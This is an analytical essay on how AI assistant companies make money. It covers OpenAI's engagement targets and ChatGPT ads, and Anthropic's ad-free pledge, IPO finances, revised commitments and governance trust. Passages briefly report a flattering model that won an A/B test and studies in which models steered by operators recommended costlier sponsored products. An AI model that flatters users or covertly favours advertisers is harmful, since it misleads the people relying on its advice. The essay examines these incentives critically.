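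In August the company treated return visits as evidence that ChatGPT was useful, but in October it made them a target with a deadline. Return visits can be a fair sign of usefulness when a team only observes them, but a team that has to raise them within three months has a reason to use any method that works, even one that doesn't make the product more useful.

OpenAI had learned this six months earlier, when a flattering model won an A/B test partly because users returned to it more often. The message also linked the need for growth to the safer model's failure to connect with users, which made a warmer model an obvious remedy. So the memo stayed within the exception but undermined OpenAI's stated reason for it.

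The company was already making ChatGPT warmer. In mid-October Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky", and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, which it had prohibited developers from offering since 2021. Letting customers choose a personality doesn't change the default, so it is a milder step than releasing another update like HH. But it also lets the most attached users easily bring back what OpenAI had reduced to protect them.

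It is not known whether ChatGPT gained its 5 percent. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief wrote that daily and weekly users "continue to produce all-time highs", but gave no figures (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Friar described a cycle in which better models attract more users, users bring in revenue, and revenue pays for the computing power to build better models. That plan doesn't require long sessions, but it would be hard to sustain without growth.

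### OpenAI retires GPT-4o

OpenAI did go against the wishes of some of its most devoted users. In January 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, it announced that it would retire the model on February 13. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number may be several times higher, since 0.1 percent of 800 million weekly users would be 800,000.

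These people complained that the newer models discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. Thousands of messages about it arrived during a live podcast with Altman, and some users tried to build their own copies through the developer access OpenAI still sold.

OpenAI deserves credit for retiring GPT-4o, but the decision put little revenue at risk. The company had brought the model back only for paying customers, so it risked losing subscriptions. If between 100,000 and 800,000 people had cancelled at $20 a month, it would have lost between $24 million and $192 million a year, which is at most about 1 percent of the annualized revenue of more than $20 billion that Friar reported for 2025. OpenAI had also waited until few people used the model, and it let users turn up the warmth of the model's successors.

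### Ads arrive in ChatGPT

In 2024, Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. By January 2026, internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for the year. On January 16, Fidji Simo announced that ChatGPT would test ads. Simo ran OpenAI's consumer products and had spent a decade at Meta, according to Digiday.

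OpenAI published principles for its ads. It promised to label them, keep them separate from answers, and not let them influence those answers. It also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and always offer some way to avoid ads. It repeated that it did not optimize for time spent, but left out clicks, which it had mentioned in August. The August statement was about how to judge the product, so charging advertisers for clicks would not directly contradict it. Still, OpenAI left clicks out three months before it began to earn money from them.

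OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, below answers to American adults on the free and $8-a-month plans, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Advertisers at first paid for views. On April 21, OpenAI began selling ads by the click, according to Battelle's *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* (2026). eMarketer's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future* reported that annualized ad revenue had passed $100 million by then. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put that figure at $1 billion. By then, most campaigns were priced by the click or set up to produce outcomes such as sales.

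### What does OpenAI earn from a longer conversation?

OpenAI sells its ads through what OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", and it suggests opening bids of $3 to $5 a click. In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a score for how well the ad suits the situation. The highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose two companies want to reach someone who is asking about recipes:

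| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal-kit company | $5.00 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Local grocer | $3.00 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The grocer wins with the lower bid and pays $2.50 a click (2.0 ÷ 0.8). This gives advertisers a reason to offer something the person might want. The company's revenue from such ads is then:

Answers given × share of answers with an ad × clicks per ad × price per click

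Ads give OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations, because more answers mean more places to show ads. But this reason is weaker when OpenAI charges by the click than when it charges by the view. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that by late March some buyers could get a thousand views for $15, down from about $60 at launch. At the launch price, each extra answer with an ad earned OpenAI about 6 cents, whatever the reader did. An ad sold by the click earns nothing until the reader clicks on it, which normally takes them out of the conversation.

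OpenAI also seems to have more ad space than it can sell. In November 2026 it made deals with two outside ad-buying platforms to fill unused space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. While space goes unsold, an extra hour of conversation adds little to ad revenue.

That could change if the business grows as much as OpenAI hopes. Battelle cites an ambition to reach $100 billion a year in ad sales in under four years, a hundred times the rate in August. Higher prices are unlikely to produce that growth, since The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reported in October that OpenAI was cutting them. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* implies that OpenAI could at most quadruple the frequency of ads on commercial queries. The rest of the growth would have to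 come from more countries, other kinds of conversation, more clicks or more use.

Battelle predicts that if ChatGPT's ads perform worse than Google's or Meta's, OpenAI will have to change the product until they do better. The prediction is based on other companies' history, and nobody has shown that this has happened at OpenAI. In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored chatbots that people can talk to after clicking an ad. This format weakens the protection that clicks provide, because a click takes people from one conversation straight into another.

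### Do ads stay out of the answers?

Language models will favor an advertiser if their operator asks them to. *Just Ask for a Table*, a 2026 paper, describes earlier tests by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, when gently steered, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. The paper also found that users could counter this by adding a short request. The most effective one reduced such recommendations 47-fold in ten open-source models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models.

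OpenAI's rule is that the model writing the answer should never receive such an instruction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ad system worked in October. The system searched for matching ads using search queries and numerical representations made from the conversation. A language model then interpreted the chat and picked candidate ads, which were checked for eligibility, relevance and engagement. An auction decided which ad appeared and its price. The system could then suppress an ad that was inappropriate or arrived too late, and a separate model wrote a neutral introduction to the ad.

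The ad system runs on different models and code from the system that writes the answers, so the answer still arrives if the ad system fails. The ad system receives information about the conversation but does not feed ads back into the answer.

This design protects individual answers better than it protects the choice of the next model. OpenAI could test two new versions of its answering model and release one because people clicked on more ads with it. Advertising would then have shaped every answer, much as return visits did with HH, even though no ad had entered any of them. An OpenAI executive named Awan told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), but outsiders cannot see which figures OpenAI compares when it chooses a model.

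The limited outside evidence mostly suggests that advertisers are not buying influence over answers. SE Ranking, which sells search marketing tools, found that in 96 percent of cases the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. That would be odd if advertisers were paying to appear in answers. A stronger test would compare answers to the same questions from accounts with and without ads, because an answer can favor a company without citing it.

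OpenAI has been less strict about where ads appear. In January it said that ads could not run near health, mental health or politics. SE Ranking nevertheless found ads on 29 percent of healthcare prompts, compared with under 3 percent in Google's AI Mode, and on some prompts about politics. Many of the healthcare prompts may have been about shopping, not symptoms. By August OpenAI was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). It had introduced the January restriction with the words "During our test", so the wording of this promise also allowed an exception.

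OpenAI appears to be following the privacy rule. Southern (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, that advertisers cannot see the queries the system writes to match their ads to conversations, and that OpenAI has no plans to show them. Withholding these queries also makes it harder for outsiders to learn why someone saw a particular ad.

Keeping ads separate from answers has not yet put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because its rivals have adopted similar rules. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveys the major assistants and finds no publicly documented system that auctions off space inside the text of an answer. If a competitor started selling recommendations and earned much more from them, OpenAI would face more pressure to abandon its rule.

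### Who pays for free access?

OpenAI's best argument for ads is that most people will not pay for an assistant. In late 2025, about 4 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, a reported 35 million people, subscribed to one of its two main paid plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83 percent of 409 users of AI assistants and similar services said they would keep using free versions that carried ads, and only 6 percent expected to switch to a paid plan.

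Free users can also turn off ads in ChatGPT if they accept lower usage limits. TechRadar's *I chose ChatGPT's ad-free option so you don't have to* tested this and found OpenAI evasive about the details. But the option makes it clear that users get more messages in exchange for seeing ads, and it lets people who can't afford to pay avoid them.

So far, though, ads pay for little of this access. The $1 billion in annualized ad revenue in August 2026 is at most 5 percent of the total Friar reported for 2025, and an even smaller share of current revenue if OpenAI's other sales have grown since. Spread over more than a billion weekly users, it comes to about 8 cents per user each month. Subscribers, business customers and investors still pay for most free use. If subscriptions stopped growing, the company would need ads more and would be more tempted to relax its rules on them.

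People with less money may see more of these ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, who created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to encounter ads. This is partly to be expected from the access argument, because people who can afford a more expensive plan don't see ads at all. If the separation between ads and answers ever failed, the people least able to afford an ad-free plan would therefore bear most of the harm.

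## Does Anthropic show that an ad-free assistant can pay its way?

Anthropic decided against ads less than three weeks after its rival OpenAI announced its own. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion without selling ads. But most of its money comes from businesses that pay for what they use, often to write software, so its success is weaker evidence about whether ordinary users can support an assistant.

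### What Anthropic promised

In its February 2026 pledge, Anthropic ruled out sponsored links beside conversations with Claude, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements users had not asked for. It gave the example of someone who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, such as stress or habits, while an ad-funded one would also have a reason to sell something. The user might not be able to tell which motive was behind a recommendation.

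That argument doesn't apply directly to ads kept separate from the answers, as ChatGPT's are. Anthropic objected to those ads too, arguing that they reward companies for the time users spend, that developers don't yet understand well how the goals they set for a model affect its behavior, and that companies tend to loosen their limits on ads once they depend on ads to meet revenue targets. OpenAI's repeated changes to its ad rules in 2026 fit the last point. Anthropic also cited its own analysis of conversations with Claude, in which an "appreciable portion" were sensitive or deeply personal. It gave no percentage, so the analysis is better evidence that such conversations exist than of how common they are.

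Anthropic still wants Claude to help people shop, by comparing products and even completing a purchase or booking, as long as the user starts the process and not an advertiser. The pledge does not mention commissions. A hotel could pay Anthropic a fee for each booking a user starts without breaking that rule, but the fee would give Anthropic a reason to prefer some hotels to others.

Anthropic can also revoke the promise. It wrote that if it ever had to reconsider, it would be "transparent about our reasons", which commits it to an explanation but not to a notice period or a vote. Anthropic criticized time spent and return visits as goals, but it did not promise to stop measuring them.

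### What the constitution asks of Claude

Anthropic addressed engagement more directly in the constitution it published in January 2026, a description of Claude's intended character that it uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people go back to because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled.

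Under the constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve should get help with learning. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find other sources.

These instructions to the model don't restrict the people who decide which model to release. Anthropic could train Claude on all of them and still choose between two finished versions by how often users return, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Companies without ads face this temptation too. *Who's in Charge?*, the analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to weaken their judgment.

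### Did the pledge win customers?

Anthropic promoted the pledge with commercials around the Super Bowl, in which an actor playing a chatbot interrupted personal advice with a sales pitch. CNBC, using data from the bank BNP Paribas, reported that Claude's daily users rose 11 percent after the game, compared with 2.7 percent for ChatGPT and 1.4 percent for Google's Gemini. Visits to Claude's website rose 6.5 percent.

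Those figures measure a burst of use around the game, and they don't show how many people subscribed or stayed. Anthropic had also released a new model three days earlier. Later that month it refused the US Defense Department's demand to drop two limits on military use of Claude, and the publicity helped make Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic soon reported that its paying subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year, but the commercials, the new model and the dispute all fell within that period.

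Even with the pledge, Claude did not become a mass product. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for ChatGPT. Sam Altman had called the commercials dishonest, since OpenAI had promised to keep ads out of answers, and said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". The second complaint is harder to dismiss because, although Anthropic offers a free version, discounts for nonprofits and training for teachers, far fewer people use Claude than ChatGPT.

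### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic had to disclose its finances in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to go public. The annual and first-half figures below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), except the 2025 loss, which comes from *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). The third-quarter figures come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

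| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | Loss of more than $8 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Loss of about $1.7 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Profit of $974 million |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put annualized revenue at about $81 billion by the end of October.

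Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into its shares, and the notes rose in value as the company did.

The prospectus divides revenue by how customers pay. According to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark published by 华尔街见闻, usage charges brought in $13.1 billion, or 80 percent of revenue, in the first half of 2026, and subscriptions brought in $3.2 billion. Subscriptions include company plans as well as the individual plans, Claude Pro and Claude Max, so individual subscribers must have contributed less than a fifth of revenue. Anthropic did not give their exact share or separate independent developers from large firms.

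Anthropic's revenue depends most on large customers. More than 11,900 had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. The five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Anthropic gave investors no count of daily users, monthly users or subscribers. At the start of the year, by contrast, OpenAI's finance chief had cited record numbers of daily and weekly users. GeekPark takes the omission as a sign that individual users matter little to Anthropic. One would also expect it of a company that doesn't sell attention, though Anthropic may well count its users privately.

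### How business revenue replaces attention

Business customers change the break-even condition for an ad-free product. If *B* is what business sales leave each month after their own costs, the company breaks even when:

*N* × (*s* × *p* − *c*) + *B* ≥ *F*

The consumer product can now lose money on every user if *B* is large enough. If the free version that lost 10 cents a month on its average user had 100 million users, it would lose $120 million a year. That would ruin a company like Neeva, but Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter.

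Anthropic has so far given up very little money by keeping its promise not to run ads. ChatGPT's ads were earning 8 cents a month per user in August 2026. At that rate, 100 million users would bring Anthropic $96 million a year, or about half a day's revenue. Even at a dollar a month per user, ads would bring in $1.2 billion a year, roughly 1.5 percent of annualized revenue. Losing a business customer because ads made Claude seem less trustworthy could cost more, since about 250 customers had each spent over $10 million in a year.

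Free users can also bring Anthropic business customers. For example, a programmer might try Claude at home and recommend it at work, leading the employer to sign a contract. Anthropic therefore records the cost of serving free users under sales and marketing. That category, which also includes partners' fees, advertising and staff, came to $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic told investors free access was largely meant to build awareness and habits of use, and that a competitor with a stronger consumer product could stop it from winning business customers this way.

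Anthropic therefore still has a commercial reason to want people to return, but it benefits most when they make a habit of using Claude for work. It needs them to find Claude good enough to recommend to an employer, and long late-night conversations do little to convince them of that.

### Is Anthropic living on its investors' money?

A company can have large revenue and still depend on investors, and Anthropic has raised more money than almost any other. By the end of June 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion. The $9.4 billion difference was less than its revenue for the second quarter alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), who criticizes much else in the prospectus, concludes that the company is profitable and has spent very little of what it raised.

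The cash figures support that view. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, while it spent $482 million on equipment. The third-quarter loss included $2.0 billion for matching employees' charitable donations, which required no cash. Without that expense, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic's preferred measure, an adjusted margin of 15 percent, makes the company look more profitable because it also excludes the shares given to employees. Those shares are a real cost to the owners, since staff would presumably want higher salaries without them.

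Anthropic's future bills are a better reason for doubt. It has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, the $451.6 billion comes to about $106 billion a year, well above October's annualized revenue. Tully found that 70 percent of the $630 billion in contracts he examined could not be cancelled. Anthropic covered most of its costs in 2026, but it must keep growing quickly to cover the costs it has already agreed to.

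If growth stalled, ads would look more attractive, but an ad business the size of ChatGPT's in August could not come close to covering the resulting shortfall.

Some of the money that lets Anthropic do without ads has also come from advertising. Rijo points out that Google and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest ad businesses, own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models. They are minority shareholders, so they can't order Anthropic to run ads, whereas WhatsApp's ad-funded backer owned it outright. But a startup without rich backers couldn't easily have bought enough computing power to compete.

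### What coding revenue can and cannot prove

Much of Anthropic's income depends on Claude Code, a tool that writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. In the third quarter of 2026, employees on Claude's Enterprise plan who did not use the tool cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5 percent of those who did use it cost about 20 times as much, up to $1,500 a month. Employers pay for the software Claude Code produces, not anyone's attention, so its success is weak evidence that an assistant for the general public can do without ads.

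The best reply is that Claude also sells to people who don't write code. An employer that pays even $50 a month for an accountant or lawyer to use Claude is paying more than twice the $20 that an individual typically pays for an assistant. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) presents the $50 as an average across non-coding users, so it doesn't reflect only a few enthusiasts. But employers are paying for these users, so the figure is weak evidence of what households would pay.

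Anthropic did not disclose how much of its subscription revenue came from individuals, which is the relevant number for households. If individuals provided a quarter of that revenue in the first half of 2026, they were paying about $1.6 billion a year, nearly 180 times what Kagi's members pay. An assistant that rented its model could do a great deal with that much money. But Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter alone, and at that annual rate, $1.6 billion would cover a little over 2 percent of them. Even if all the subscription revenue came from individuals, their payments would cover only about 9 percent.

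Anthropic is therefore good evidence that a company can keep a consumer assistant free of ads alongside a large business that sells to employers. Pi survives the same way, on a much smaller scale. Neither example shows that revenue from consumers alone would cover the cost of developing a leading model.

### Is paid usage another engagement metric?

Anthropic may not sell attention, but it does sell usage, and it highlights the growth of that usage to investors. Its net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September, meaning that a group of customers who had spent $100 a year earlier was now spending $900. Anthropic excludes individual subscribers from the calculation because spending at a fixed price can't grow this way.

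A company paid by usage earns more when its assistant takes ten steps on a task that needs six. As in Bing's experiment, a team could mistake the wasted effort for success, and here the customer would also pay for the extra steps.

Business customers are better placed than consumers to resist because they see an invoice and can compare the work with its price. Many have begun to complain. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a Bain consultancy survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40 percent reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. Anthropic has had to respond. It told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 completed customers' tasks for 40 percent less than the previous model, and lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

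Anthropic has another reason not to waste computing power. It has had more demand than it could serve, so a wasteful task for one customer uses capacity it could have sold to another. That will change if the computing power it has ordered arrives faster than demand grows. Anthropic must pay for most of that capacity whether or not anyone uses it, so it would then have a strong incentive to find uses for it, including longer tasks and perhaps longer conversations.

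Individuals could also lose some protection. Under a flat monthly price, Anthropic earns nothing from an extra hour of chat. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes expects AI companies to replace subscriptions with charges for usage. If Anthropic did this with Claude Pro, it could keep its promise not to show ads and still earn more from every additional message.

### The promises that Anthropic changed

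Anthropic can revoke the ad pledge, so the best guide to how long it may last is the company's record on other commitments, which is mixed.

In June 2024, Anthropic said it did not train its models on what users submitted without their explicit permission. In August 2025, it asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train on their chats, with the switch on by default. If they left it on, Anthropic could keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic said the data would improve its models and help it detect abuse, and that users stayed in control. Critics said the pop-up's large "Accept" button drew attention away from the small switch.

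This broke the promise unless accepting a preset choice counts as explicit permission. Many people would say it does not, given how few change a default. The new terms did not apply to business customers, who generally insist on confidentiality and provide most of Anthropic's revenue. The company took more data from consumers, who had less power to refuse, though it did not sell the data to advertisers.

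Anthropic changed a more important commitment in February 2026, the same month as the ad pledge. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In the new version, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if rivals carried on. The new policy also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic promised regular risk reports, some with outside review.

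Kaplan's argument is serious, because a pause by the most careful company could leave the lead to less careful ones. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to stop matters only when the company would lose something by stopping. Mowshowitz finds the same attitude in the prospectus, where Anthropic supports slowing the most advanced development, but only if the rest of the industry does too. The one step it would take alone is admitting outside evaluators. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

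In its November filing, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" reach the revised policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger further safety requirements.

Anthropic also changed its position on money from the Gulf states, although it had made no formal promise about it. In 2024 it reportedly ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer of its shares on national security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published an internal message in which chief executive Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators", but wrote that it was hard to run a business on the rule that no bad person should ever benefit. He wanted investments that gave the investors no influence, and still opposed putting the most powerful data centers in the region. Qatar's sovereign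 wealth fund joined a funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, joined another in February 2026.

### The promises that it has kept

Anthropic has not always yielded to commercial pressure. In February 2026, it risked a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million by refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to other contractors as well. Anthropic went to court, and Nolan reports that the dispute was continuing in October. The refusal may have attracted customers who admired it, but Anthropic could not have counted on that at the time.

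Enforcing ordinary usage rules can also be expensive for Anthropic. The company estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking those rules. That share of its revenue for the first nine months is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, probably far more than it would have earned from ads.

Anthropic has also kept the ad pledge. Rijo found no ad-supported plan or sponsored answers in the prospectus. The company then went public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price.

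Anthropic broke no promise by going public, but doing so changed who can put pressure on it. Early investors can now sell their shares on the market, whereas Ello's investors needed the company to find a buyer. New shareholders will see Anthropic's growth every quarter and can sell if it slows. They can't easily force a change of policy, because the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) and a separate trust can choose most of the directors. Employees may be a stronger check. Anthropic warned investors that many had joined for its safety mission and might leave if they believed it was not living up to its values.

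In December 2026, Anthropic's pledge to stay ad-free was only ten months old, and the company had kept it during a period of very rapid growth. The pledge would be harder to keep if business customers cut their spending while Anthropic still had to pay for computing power.

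## Can a charter, a trust or a law hold a company to its promise?

Anthropic can drop its ad pledge at any time, provided it explains why. A company that wants to make a more binding promise can write a purpose into its charter, give an outside body power over its board, or prevent its shares from being sold. Legislatures and courts can bind every competitor at once. The strength of each of these constraints depends on who can enforce or undo it.

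### Public benefit status permits restraint

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, created the public benefit corporation in August 2013, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*. Ello, Kagi, Bluesky, Inflection and Anthropic all took this form. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

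Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who want to forgo profit. Suppose ads would earn an assistant $1 billion a year. One board might reject them because they could encourage the company to prolong conversations, while another might accept them because the money would pay for safety research and free access. Both decisions are probably lawful, because under the Delaware Code directors have met their duty if a decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

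Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2 percent. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, 2026, that meant about 22,500 shares, or little more than a millionth of the company. Users have no claim, because under the statute directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is for. Even a shareholder who wins might get no money from the directors. Delaware companies commonly shield directors from paying damages for anything short of bad faith or disloyalty, and a failure to balance counts as neither unless the directors had a conflict of interest or the charter is stricter.

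A public benefit corporation must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to its shareholders. Abandoning the status has also become easier. Delaware repealed its requirement of a two-thirds vote in 2020, so a company now needs only its board's approval and a majority of the voting shares, unless its charter requires a larger vote. No Delaware court appears to have found directors in breach of the balancing duty.

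The statute allows a much stricter charter. A company could name protection from compulsive use as its public benefit, publish a report every year, have an outsider certify it, and define a failure to balance the interests as a breach of loyalty. It could also ban specific practices outright, as Ello did with ads. Few founders would want a charter this strict, because it would give a hostile shareholder more grounds to sue.

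Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit corporation status allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The company therefore also changed who elects them.

### Anthropic's trust chooses directors, not products

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a single "Class T" share, which carries no right to profits but lets it elect and remove most of the board. The founders' company holds another special share, with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, and so controls the election of the other directors. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast that vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

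| Board seats | Who fills them | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one seat vacant |
| 3 | Shareholders, with the founders holding a majority | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi |

The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it looks. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that when the trust fills one designated seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. If the employees sided with the committee, the trust would have only three directors of its own choosing, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz presumably means this when he writes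 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

In October the trust didn't have a working majority because it had not replaced Jay Kreps, who had resigned in May. The chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force just before the listing, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

Shareholders may also be able to override the trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who had helped design the trust, described three ways to amend it. Two needed the trustees' consent. The third, which they called a failsafe, needed only a large enough majority of shareholders, and the required majority would rise over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not judge the trust's independence because they did not know how large the majority had to be.

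The question was still open three years later. loops found no such override in the company's charter, which requires the trust's consent to convert the trust's share, and inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, also described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

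The company and some large, long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement, as Morley and colleagues explain, but users can't. The trustees choose their own successors, so a lot depends on who they are. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Even a fully independent trust would probably not defend the ad pledge. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions, and that the trust would be concerned with extreme events such as catastrophic risks from future models. A plan to sell ads looks much more like an ordinary commercial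 decision. The trustees could still replace directors who approved it, but the trust's purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, doesn't mention ads or the time users spend on a product.

The trust gives better protection against the kinds of deals that ended other companies' promises. While the two special shares exist, nobody can take over Anthropic by buying shares alone. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company, but the trust's share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic must also warn the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. The warning does not itself give the trust a veto, but a similar one might have been useful at Inflection, whose technology Microsoft licensed without buying the company.

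Investors accepted all this. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) had suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some of them to pay less for its shares. Anthropic still raised nearly $120 billion, counting a private sale alongside the public one, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of that in shares with no general vote. Some investors may have paid less than they would have for ordinary shares, but the structure didn't prevent Anthropic from raising money. Investors might have been less accommodating to a startup that fewer people wanted to own.

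No conflict between the trust and the company has become public. The trust has had the right to elect a majority of the board only since February 2026, and during that time Anthropic's revenue grew so fast that the company seldom faced a hard choice between profit and mission.

### OpenAI's foundation answers to two attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power over the company once, in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman. It had the legal right to dismiss him but could not keep him out. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back within days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety.

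In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the corporation but can appoint and remove every director. This gives the foundation more formal power than Anthropic's trust, which shares the board with the founders.

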